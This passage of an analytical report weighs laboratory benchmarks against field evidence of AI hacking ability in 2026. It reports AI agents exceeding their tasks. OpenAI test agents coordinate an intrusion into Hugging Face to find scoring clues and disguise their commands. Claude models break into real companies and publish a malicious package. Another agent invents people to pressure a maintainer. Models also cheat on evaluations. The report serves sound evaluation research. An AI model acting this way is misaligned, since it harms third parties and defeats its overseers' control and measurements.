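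GPT-6 Cyber's work on the Linux kernel came closer to such a comparison. The Tribune's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber to find and fix security flaws* reports that the model reproduced 1,724 flaws and developed working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited 166 with the same testing system. Of the 948 flaws, 588 were previously unknown, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*. Recall can't explain the exploits for those 588, which show that AI can now exploit large numbers of new flaws in a heavily studied system. OpenAI's count does not separate attacks over a network, which Mythos Preview had failed to carry out in April, from attacks that need an account on the machine.

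The Linux search cost $1.2 million, according to TechCrunch's reporting as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). If that figure covers all costs, each exploit cost about $1,270 on average, or about $2,040 if only the previously unknown flaws are counted. These averages include the failures, so they avoid the hindsight problem of the $50 run. The cost of a particular exploit may still differ from the average, because some flaws are much harder to exploit than others.

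GPT-6 Cyber also helped defenders by identifying 30 known Firefox problems that were more serious than people had thought. An attacker who can do this may not need a previously unknown flaw, because maintainers often take longer to fix flaws that look minor.

The hacking contest Pwn2Own, where researchers win money by demonstrating exploits for unknown flaws to judges, offers a rare comparison between AI and human attackers. Two days before the 2026 contest in Berlin, Mozilla fixed a flaw that researchers had found with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and five of the six Firefox entries then withdrew (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Most likely, several teams had built their attacks on that flaw. If so, AI had found a flaw that skilled people independently considered worth attacking, though the teams may have had other reasons to withdraw.

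Firefox also shows that a defence can hold after a model has found a way to start an attack. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes logs in which the model repeatedly tried to escape the browser's sandbox by a route that human researchers had used before. The attempts failed because Mozilla had since changed the browser's design to close that route. Few published accounts include such failures, which show more about what still stops a model than another count of flaws would.

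In controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models combined several flaws to escape from isolated virtual machines and run code on the host computers.

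## Break-ins by AI agents during security tests

In 2026, AI agents under test broke into real organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. The testers had not planned this, but they knew which model was running, what instructions it had and nearly everything it did. Such complete evidence about an attack on a real target is unusual, because AI providers usually lack information about what happened to the victim, and security firms usually lack information about what the model did.

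### The Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, the company had switched off the safeguards that its products use to block hacking. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or each other.

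OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the agents' records at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the test was scored.

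The isolation failed because agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a commercial program that OpenAI used to supply them with software packages. On 10 July one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials left in a public dataset and shared them with the others. The next day agents exploited weaknesses in how Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets, first to read confidential data and then to run their own commands. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one part of the system to having administrative access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together). By 13 July, when Hugging Face cut them off, they had downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging.

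The evidence that the intrusion happened and that AI carried it out is very strong, because Hugging Face and OpenAI reached matching conclusions from largely separate records. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed it to an autonomous agent system on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own models were probably responsible. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, based on logs from an outside machine that the agents had used. The two companies connected their investigations when OpenAI found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

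METR's work adds evidence that the agents chose the steps themselves, because it had about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning. But the transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read them. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had disguised as other commands. The disguises METR found were small experiments, though it could not rule out subtler ones. Assessing the extent of the damage was outside METR's remit, so accounts of it come from the two companies and the security firms that advised them.

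### How hard the target was

OpenAI concluded that agents can successfully attack "hardened production environments". In the commentary *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, independent software developer Willison (2026) called the attack very sophisticated. Security vendors were less impressed. Elastic, which sells intrusion-detection software, described the path through Hugging Face as familiar and said its existing rules checked for such behaviour. McKerchar, writing for the security firm Sophos, thought the episode showed more about failed containment than about the attacker.

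The vendors' point is about how easily a defender could have noticed the attack, not how hard it was to carry out. An intruder who moves between machines in a familiar way may still have needed an unusual flaw to get in. Hugging Face was a harder target than most of those in the Cairn attacks. The agents had to work out how to turn its own data-processing system against it. However, the leaked credentials let them upload files as genuine users, and a service that processes strangers' files gives an attacker a lot to try. Some defences held. For example, one agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but it never reached the working product.

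The flaws in Artifactory are stronger evidence of an ability to find zero-days. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, reproduced the flaws with OpenAI and tested fixes, so the finding does not depend on the agents' own reports. Willison points out that the release notes for a corrected version credit OpenAI with finding eight catalogued flaws. The break-in itself probably used fewer, because OpenAI later used its models to search its infrastructure for more weaknesses.

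Hundreds of agents worked for days, shared tools and sometimes sacrificed their own tasks to run an experiment for the group. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a very long time to work. The incident is therefore evidence about what a large group of agents can do, and an attacker who wanted the same result might have to pay for a large group too. For estimating a success rate, the 700 agents count as one campaign against one company, because once one agent had found a way in, the others could copy it.

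The incident is also evidence of different abilities in the two models. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate and did not intend to release. This model developed the main route into Hugging Face. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. One Sol agent repeated a method that the research model had already used and ran code on another part of the system, but Hugging Face's controls blocked its attempts to go much further. This is good evidence that Sol, which OpenAI sells with safeguards, could use a new attack, but much weaker evidence that it could have devised one. Astra, OpenAI's next model, took no part, so the break-in is not direct evidence for its rating. A related model with different training took part in a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

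The agents may have been able to do more to Hugging Face than they did. They were looking for information about a test, and nobody had told them to find the company's most valuable data or cause damage.

### Anthropic's search of its own tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents across six runs. In each, Claude was looking for a flag in a fictional company's network and had been told it had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had left a connection open.

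| Model | What it did | How hard the target was | Ability shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Easy: basic techniques were enough | Turning simple weaknesses into access to data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen systems ran it, and Claude used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems | Fairly easy: the company's scanner installed new packages automatically | Carrying out a long plan despite repeated obstacles |
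| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application | Easy: the application exposed credentials and had a well-known type of flaw | Finding a weak target and exploiting it |

Anthropic says that Claude did not find or exploit any complex vulnerabilities. The cases are therefore weak evidence about zero-days and about well-defended companies.

These break-ins do provide evidence that the GTG-1002 campaign did not, because in that campaign people approved each exploitation and checked Claude's results. In these tests, Claude worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run with no human turns, and it still got into real systems. Anthropic also identified the models this time.

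In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven runs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems in January 2026, after trying and failing to abandon its task. Anthropic has studied this case less closely but does not consider it more severe than the others. It happened eight months before the Cairn attack on East Asian universities. A model could therefore break into real systems without human direction well before investigators documented criminals and spies letting agents do so.

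### Why three in 141,006 is not a success rate

Six runs out of 141,006 is about 0.004%, or one in 23,500. It is tempting to read this as the chance that Claude escapes from a test, or as its chance of success when it attacks a real company. It is neither, because a break-in requires an open connection, an attempt on a real target and the skill to succeed:

P(break-in) = P(open connection) × P(attempt, given a connection) × P(success, given an attempt)

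Only the last factor measures hacking ability. Most of Anthropic's hacking tests have no internet connection, and the flag was supposed to be inside the test, so in most runs the model had neither the opportunity nor a reason to attack anyone else. Runs in which the model solved the puzzle and stopped therefore shouldn't be counted as failed break-ins.

Suppose 600 of the runs had an open connection and Claude attacked real systems in 12 of them (both numbers are invented). Six successes would be a success rate of 50%, nearly 12,000 times the apparent rate. If Claude had attacked in all 600, the success rate would be 1%. The published count is consistent with both. The count also can't be used as an escape rate, because the connection was already open in these cases and Claude did not have to defeat any isolation.

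The fraction also depends on how widely Anthropic searched. The first search missed the fourth incident because it had missed a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking, and found no further cases as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about 2,900 times lower than six in 141,006, even though the number of known break-ins had risen.

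Four of the six runs repeated the same test with Opus 4.7, which attacked the same company each time, so the six runs are not six independent successes. Those four suggest that Opus 4.7 could repeat the break-in, but they provide little evidence of how it would fare against a different company.

### Cases at Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute

Meta disclosed in August that its Muse Spark model had exploited a flaw in another company's service during a test. CTV News reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, the firm involved in Anthropic's cases. Because the companies shared a tester, their cases are not independent evidence of how often isolation fails. They are separate evidence of ability, since a different model did the hacking in Meta's case. How much ability it showed is hard to judge. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*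 (Huo, 2026) describes Meta's statement as brief and vague. The statement did not name the victim, and a "security vulnerability" could be anything from a default password to a zero-day. Google has also confirmed break-ins during tests, and The Indian Express put the number of companies at three. Neither that count nor Meta's single case shows by itself how well the victims had defended themselves.

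*Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks in July, with seven models. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%).

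These percentages measure how often a model went beyond its task, and most of the serious attempts failed. In the worst case, an agent using Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer recognised that the code was malicious and rejected it. The target was moderately hard because the agent had to deceive an attentive person to get in. The agent showed that it could plan and sustain such a deception, but not that it could succeed. The runs were also not fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

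### Ability and willingness

A model that does not break in during a test may lack the ability or may not have tried, so the number of break-ins is a poor way to rank models by ability.

Two of Anthropic's cases involved models that the company considers roughly equally capable, its internal research model and Mythos 5. The research model stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real, while Mythos 5 continued despite strong signs that it was on the real internet. In July, Anthropic accepted Claude's stated belief that the targets were part of the exercise. By September, it had decided that this reasoning was biased towards finishing the task. That revision changes the assessment of the model's conduct but not the evidence of its hacking ability.

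Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This drop does not show that the newer models are less able to hack. OpenAI found that running its models with the harness and standing instructions from its products, without changing the models themselves, could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside the task more than a hundredfold. A user who removed those instructions would have the original model, with every ability it had used against Hugging Face.

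## Laboratory tests of hacking ability compared with events outside

To measure ability separately from willingness, evaluators tell models to attack, give them all the same target and record each attempt. Some evaluators set isolated puzzles, some ask for an exploit for a known flaw, and others ask the model to take over a simulated network (a cyber range).

### Puzzles and exploit-writing tests

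In a capture-the-flag puzzle, a model must break into one small system and retrieve a hidden string. Cybench contains 40 professional-level puzzles, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview essentially saturated it. AISI has its own puzzles in four grades of difficulty, and no model could solve the expert grade before April 2025. About a year later, according to the technology news site The Decoder, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.4% of attempts at that grade and Mythos Preview in 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error.

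Puzzles test one skill at a time, often on small programs written for the purpose. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes the 898-task test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face. The tasks use real flaws in ordinary programs, in the Linux kernel, and in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model received the source code, an input that triggers the flaw, and two hours to turn it into an attack that runs unauthorised code. The researchers then repeated the successful attacks with standard defences switched on.

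| Model | Exploits using the assigned flaw | Exploits using any flaw | Assigned-flaw exploits that worked with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |

Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 depends on how the test is run and scored. It is 31% if only the assigned flaw counts, 8% if any flaw counts, and more than twofold with defences on. Wang and colleagues chose to count only the assigned flaw because this gives a controlled comparison, and because a model may already know of other flaws in old software. An attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, so counting any flaw is closer to what happens outside the laboratory. Testing with defences on is closer still, because real systems normally have them.

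Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6 partly because it often classified a flaw as impossible to exploit early on and stopped. A low score can therefore reflect stopping early as well as a lack of skill. The maximum is also well below 898, because perhaps 60 to 70% of the flaws permit such an attack, according to what the test's developers told Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra later scored 42.4%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, or roughly two-thirds of the likely maximum.

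In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) measured how far models get through 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. They gave nine models 41 known flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine, along with the code that fixed them, and kept the engine's normal defences on. The eight publicly available models usually reached the faulty code, and the stronger ones often caused a crash, but only GPT-5.5 ran its own code, on one flaw and only with OpenAI's own harness. Mythos Preview, the ninth model, did so on 18 flaws. The two models had been level on the puzzles, which therefore did not show this difference. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100% on *ExploitBench*, so this test is now saturated too.

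### Cyber ranges

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agent has to move through several machines and steal data from a protected internal database. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

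AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. That range simulates an attack on industrial equipment. With so few attempts, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 7% and 65%. If the two versions had been equally good at "The Last Ones", the newer one would still have led by at least the observed margin about 18% of the time.

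Neither range had active defenders, and the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range simulates a company that does confidential research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separately administered Windows networks, automated security software and a dedicated machine for administrators. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no planted way in. The model had to gain administrative control of the research network without guidance on how to do so.

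In December 2026 AISI announced that two models had succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, with a twelfth lost to an unrelated technical fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

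Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. But all 12 runs were against the same network, so this figure measures the model's reliability against that network, not the share of hardened companies it could break into.

The conditions also favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no person or AI was watching the network and responding to alarms. One Windows protection for stored passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A setup error in a router let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach protected services without breaking into the outward-facing computers, though the models still had no login credentials. The result is therefore strong evidence of what the models can do once inside a network, but only weak evidence about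 whether they could get in.

Some of the range's unrealistic features may have made the task harder. It had no real users and none of the forgotten old machines that build up in a company, and real intruders often rely on both. Help Net Security also reports AISI's view that a better harness, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve these results.

The missing defenders could matter a great deal. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded 41 to 100% of the time on undefended networks. Against a defender based on Opus 4.6, the attacker took none of the 15 machines in one scenario. In another, it needed three times as long to break in and captured 45% fewer machines. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that agents could get some attacks past a machine's defences but left warning signals in doing so. Neither study tested models as strong as GPT-6.2 Astra, so it is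 unclear whether an AI defender would have stopped the attacks on Zero Energy.

Some laboratory tests now use real targets. FrontierCyber tests whether models can find zero-days in real software and hardware. It was built by Irregular, the testing firm involved in the accidental break-ins at Anthropic and Meta. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top grade, "Elite". Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels only partly reflect how difficult the challenges are for models.

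### Strengths and weaknesses of each kind of evidence

| | Laboratory tests | Field evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Known model | Evaluators know the exact version | The provider knows it, but outside investigators may have to guess |
| Attempt record | Complete, although evaluators may publish only averages | Usually missing or partial |
| Comparison group | Other models on the same task, and sometimes human experts | None, because nobody sees the same attack without AI |
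| Realism of defences | Often weakened, and seldom with anyone responding | Real, but attackers can choose weak targets |
| Effort spent | Evaluators set a budget and record it | Often unknown, and may change from month to month |
| Timing relative to release | Can come before release | Usually comes afterwards, except for break-ins during testing |
| Risk of memorised answers | High when puzzles or flaws are public | Low for zero-days, higher for published flaws |
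| Outside verification | Anyone with access to the model can repeat a public test, but not a private one | Victims and software makers can confirm the effects, but often not AI's part |

The risk of memorised answers depends on how evaluators score the test. Lee and Brumley changed the layout of the program's memory between rounds, so an exploit copied from a published article would fail. They saw models recall general techniques, as human experts do, but could not rule out that some had also recalled specific exploits. In one case, Mythos Preview succeeded by a route that Lee and the original exploit's author had discussed only in private and rejected as too complex to work reliably, so the model is unlikely to have read about it.

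Laboratory scores can also be too high because models cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to reach the answer by a forbidden route, such as attacking the testing software. The share of runs with such attempts ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. AISI reads transcripts by hand so that successful cheating does not inflate its published results. An unplanned way in can spoil a test because the model has not shown the skill the evaluators wanted to measure, but a real attacker can use any route that works.

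Field evidence usually reflects the effect of safeguards, while laboratory tests of maximum ability are run without them. When Wang and colleagues restored OpenAI's usual filters, these blocked GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88% of tasks, and the model made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. A model can therefore score highly with safeguards off even if there is little misuse of it in practice.

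Laboratory tests and outside events may also involve different attackers. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that evaluators often don't state how skilled, rich or patient the imagined attacker is. In AISI's ranges, the model works alone towards a goal, much as it might for a user with no hacking skill. The GTG-1002 operators were skilled and checked the model's work, so a group like theirs may achieve more than a test of the model alone suggests.

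### How the budget changes a score

A test score also depends on how much work the evaluator allows the model to do, usually measured in tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at ten million would have recorded only failures, even for a model that could finish with a larger budget.

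AISI also expresses ability as a time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models tested, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about two hours to about 14. The measured trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

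AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost only around $10 on average.

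METR (2026) concludes that a raw score is enough if extra spending hardly changes it, but that otherwise the measure has to account for spending. *ExploitGym* contains both cases. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes and stayed at about 15 exploits. Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well after two hours, so its two-hour score understated what it could do. More time would not have brought Opus 4.6 up to Mythos Preview's level, so the difference between them is one of ability.

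### What tests showed when two notable attacks occurred

The test result closest in time to GTG-1002 is for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released about two weeks after it detected the campaign, so the attackers probably used an earlier model. AISI estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. That level of ability seems far too low for an espionage campaign that Anthropic's head of threat intelligence thought would otherwise have needed about ten people.

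The puzzle results are compatible with the campaign, because the attackers' harness had split the work into small tasks. Suppose an intrusion consisted of ten tasks and the model had an 80% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all ten would be 0.8^10, or about 11%, so attacks on 30 organisations would succeed about three times. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successes. But the number of tasks is invented. With five tasks, the same calculation gives about ten successes, and with 20 it gives fewer than one. The puzzle results could not have predicted the campaign, because they left out the harness, the number of targets and the people who caught the model's mistakes.

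The range results could have misled people more seriously. AISI tested Sonnet 4.5 on "The Last Ones" with up to 100 million tokens, and it never finished. But people using a model of about that generation had already broken into several real companies, so it would have been wrong to conclude that such models posed no threat to them. The test showed that the model could not complete one particular attack alone. In GTG-1002, the attackers' model had to complete parts of many attacks, with people approving the important steps.

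Nobody has publicly identified the model used for the criminal zero-day that Google announced in May 2026, so the best comparison is with the models that criminals could have used that spring. *ExploitBench* suggests that these models were poor at attacking Chrome's JavaScript engine, but the criminals didn't need that skill. Their script exploited a logic error to skip a login step and didn't manipulate memory.

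CVE-Bench is closer to real attacks because it uses 40 web applications with known flaws. Lee and Brumley report that agents exploited up to 13% of them, but consider such flaws much simpler than those in a browser engine. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 succeeded about half the time on AISI's expert puzzles. These results make it very plausible that a public model could have written the criminals' script, but the style of the code was already good evidence of that.

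Google's published evidence left open whether AI had found the flaw in this case. The laboratory evidence was also weakest on this question, because in June 2026 Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code.

### The same models in tests and in real break-ins

The accidental break-ins during security tests allow a better comparison, because the companies knew which models were responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed "The Last Ones", according to The Decoder, but never solved Zero Energy. It also got partway against Hugging Face before the company's controls stopped it. The test results and the break-in agree only roughly, because Hugging Face and Zero Energy had different weaknesses.

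Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored very low on *ExploitGym*, yet Opus 4.7 and an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into real systems during Anthropic's tests. Opus 4.7 needed only basic techniques, not the exploit-writing skill that *ExploitGym* measures, so a model with a low score may still be able to harm badly protected companies.

There is a similar gap between test results and real attacks for free models. In the Cairn campaign documented by Palo Alto Networks, attackers used models from DeepSeek and Zhipu to compromise about half of the known targets. On the test range "The Last Ones", Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5, which never finished. The gap exists partly because a range is a single fixed target, whereas attackers can try many organisations and abandon the difficult ones.

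Price adds to this advantage. The Decoder reports AISI's estimate that a range run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 but $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. If each run targeted a different organisation and had an independent 2% chance of success (an invented figure), the chance of at least one success would be 76%.

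Tests of closed models can also give early warning of what attackers will be able to do with models that no provider monitors. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

### Epoch AI's analysis of Mythos Preview

In June 2026, Epoch AI compared both kinds of evidence for a single model. It combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index to measure exploit writing, then plotted models' scores by date. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

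According to the index, some people thought the two models were equal because several benchmarks were close to saturation and some early results came from a weaker preliminary version of Mythos Preview. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from newer tests on which models still had room to improve, including *ExploitGym*, *ExploitBench* and AISI's ranges.

The seven-month figure is less certain than the conclusion that Mythos Preview was ahead. The intervals for the two models overlap, and the benchmarks count success differently. Some average the results of single attempts, while others give credit if any of eight or 12 attempts succeeds. But every model had the same number of turns on *ExploitBench*, so extra turns can't explain Mythos Preview's lead there. The evidence of a large improvement in exploit writing is strong.

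To judge whether Mythos Preview was also better at finding flaws in real software, Epoch AI counted the flaws rated high or critical that 21 notable organisations had published. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected both figures to grow, because organisations often publish flaws some time after discovering them.

The rise coincided with Mythos Preview's arrival, and several organisations that used it were impressed. Mozilla considered it as good as elite human researchers, although the model found no new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said three weeks of work with AI was equivalent to a year of human penetration testing, but it was referring to several frontier models, including OpenAI's, so its comment is weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better than its rivals.

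### Why more spending could produce the same rise

Anthropic's programme for giving defenders access to Mythos Preview included up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and OpenAI was funding similar work. Organisations were therefore searching much harder at the same time as they received a better model. The number of flaws found depends on both:

flaws found = money spent × flaws found per dollar

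The May count was 3.62 times the baseline. Spending 3.62 times as much on an equally good model would produce that rise. So would spending the same amount on a model that found 3.62 times as many flaws per dollar, or increasing both spending and flaws found per dollar by a factor of 1.9.

A search usually becomes less productive as it continues, because the easy flaws are found first. If the number of flaws found grows with the square root of spending, then without a better model, spending would have to rise about sixfold to explain April and 13-fold to explain May. A programme worth up to $100 million could have produced such increases if the organisations had previously spent little on AI searches. Epoch AI does not give their earlier spending, so neither a better model nor higher spending can be ruled out as the explanation.

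Other evidence makes the spending explanation more plausible. AISLE had used earlier models to find many flaws, and Mythos Preview added only one confirmed security flaw in curl, which other AI tools had already searched. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were very good at finding flaws. It thinks Mythos Preview's advantages may be more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better, which would save the people who check its reports a lot of time.

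The rise is weak evidence that Mythos Preview could find far more flaws per dollar than earlier models, because it would have been likely even if the model found no more. It is much stronger evidence that the AI available by spring 2026 could find serious flaws in large numbers when somebody paid for the search. It would also be worrying if older models could have found the same flaws given more money, because the dangerous capability would then have existed before Mythos Preview, in models that many more people could use.

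### What an equal-budget comparison would require

Epoch AI's count covers only two of the four combinations needed to separate effort from ability.

| | 2025 level of spending | Spring 2026 level of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and models of 2025 | 100 (baseline) | Unknown |
| Mythos Preview and other new models | Unknown | 362 (May) |

The most useful missing figure, at the top right, is the number of flaws the older models would have found with the larger budget. If it is about 360, spending explains the rise, but if it is only slightly more than 100, the newer models' ability explains most of it. A figure of 200 would suggest that spending doubled the number of flaws found and that better models multiplied it by a further 1.8.

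Researchers could obtain these figures by running an old model and a new one on separate copies of the same programs, taken from a date after both models' training data ends. Both models would have equally good harnesses, and the runs would be repeated several times at several budgets. Reviewers who didn't know which model had written each report would then count the serious flaws that were real. Separate copies matter because in real software the new model searches only after developers have fixed what the old one found, which makes the new model look worse. This may have happened with curl.

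The researchers would also have to decide whether "equal" means equal turns or equal spending. *ExploitBench* gave every model 300 turns, but a run cost about $204 on average with Mythos Preview and $51 with GPT-5.5, so an attacker could run GPT-5.5 four times as often for the same money. Lee and Brumley ran GPT-5.5 123 times without OpenAI's harness, and it never completed the ladder. Assuming the runs are independent, its success rate was at most about 2.4%, and four times as many runs should produce at most 12 successes on average. Mythos Preview succeeded on 18 different flaws in 123 runs, so it is still better at writing exploits when the budgets are equal in dollars.

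## Which attacks are detected, attributed to AI and published

Whether the public learns of a real-world attack often depends on its outcome, whereas laboratory evaluators usually decide what to record before they know how a model will perform. An attack becomes public evidence of AI ability only if someone notices it, an investigator recognises AI's part in it, and a person who knows both decides to publish. Journalists then choose which reports most people hear about. Some kinds of attack are more likely than others to get through each of these steps.

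Visibility is the share of AI-assisted campaigns that pass the first three filters. The table follows two invented sets of campaigns.

| | Low visibility | High visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns that used AI | 1,000 | 50 |
| Someone notices the attack | 200 (20%) | 25 (50%) |
| An investigator recognises AI's part | 50 (25% of those noticed) | 20 (80% of those noticed) |
| Someone publishes a report | 10 (20% of those recognised) | 10 (50% of those recognised) |

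Ten public reports could represent 1,000 campaigns if 1% of campaigns are detected, attributed to AI and published, or 50 campaigns if 20% are. Dividing the number of reports by this percentage gives the number of campaigns, but outsiders rarely know the percentage.

A lack of reports is just as hard to interpret. If each campaign had a 1% chance of being detected, attributed to AI and published, 50 independent campaigns would produce no reports about 60% of the time. If the chance were 20%, that would happen about one time in 70,000.

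### Careless attackers are easier to catch

Much of the evidence about exploit_agent and Cairn came from servers that attackers had left open. Earlier in 2026 Google found another open server, which ran a system called Recon. According to Help Net Security, Recon soon became a dashboard for managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. Attackers who protect their servers with a password are much less likely to appear in this kind of evidence.

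This bias probably makes AI look less useful to attackers than it is, because skilled operators may get more out of the same models. But it may also make attacks look more autonomous than they usually are, because attackers who let agents run unattended may also neglect to check a server's settings. In the case Unit 42 reconstructed from session logs, the agent itself had exposed the attacker's files.

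Detection also depends on the target. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews the zero-days that Google knew attackers had exploited in 2025. Fourteen affected edge devices, such as routers and security appliances at the boundary of a network. Charrier and colleagues think the true number is higher, because most of these devices can't run the software that detects intrusions on ordinary computers. Browser exploitation fell to a historic low. They credit better browser security, but add that attackers have become better at hiding, which would also lower the count.

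Defenders may detect a smaller share of attacks as attackers improve. Google expects agent frameworks to become stealthier, Help Net Security reports. The number of detected attacks could then stay flat or fall even as the actual number rises.

### Recognising AI's part

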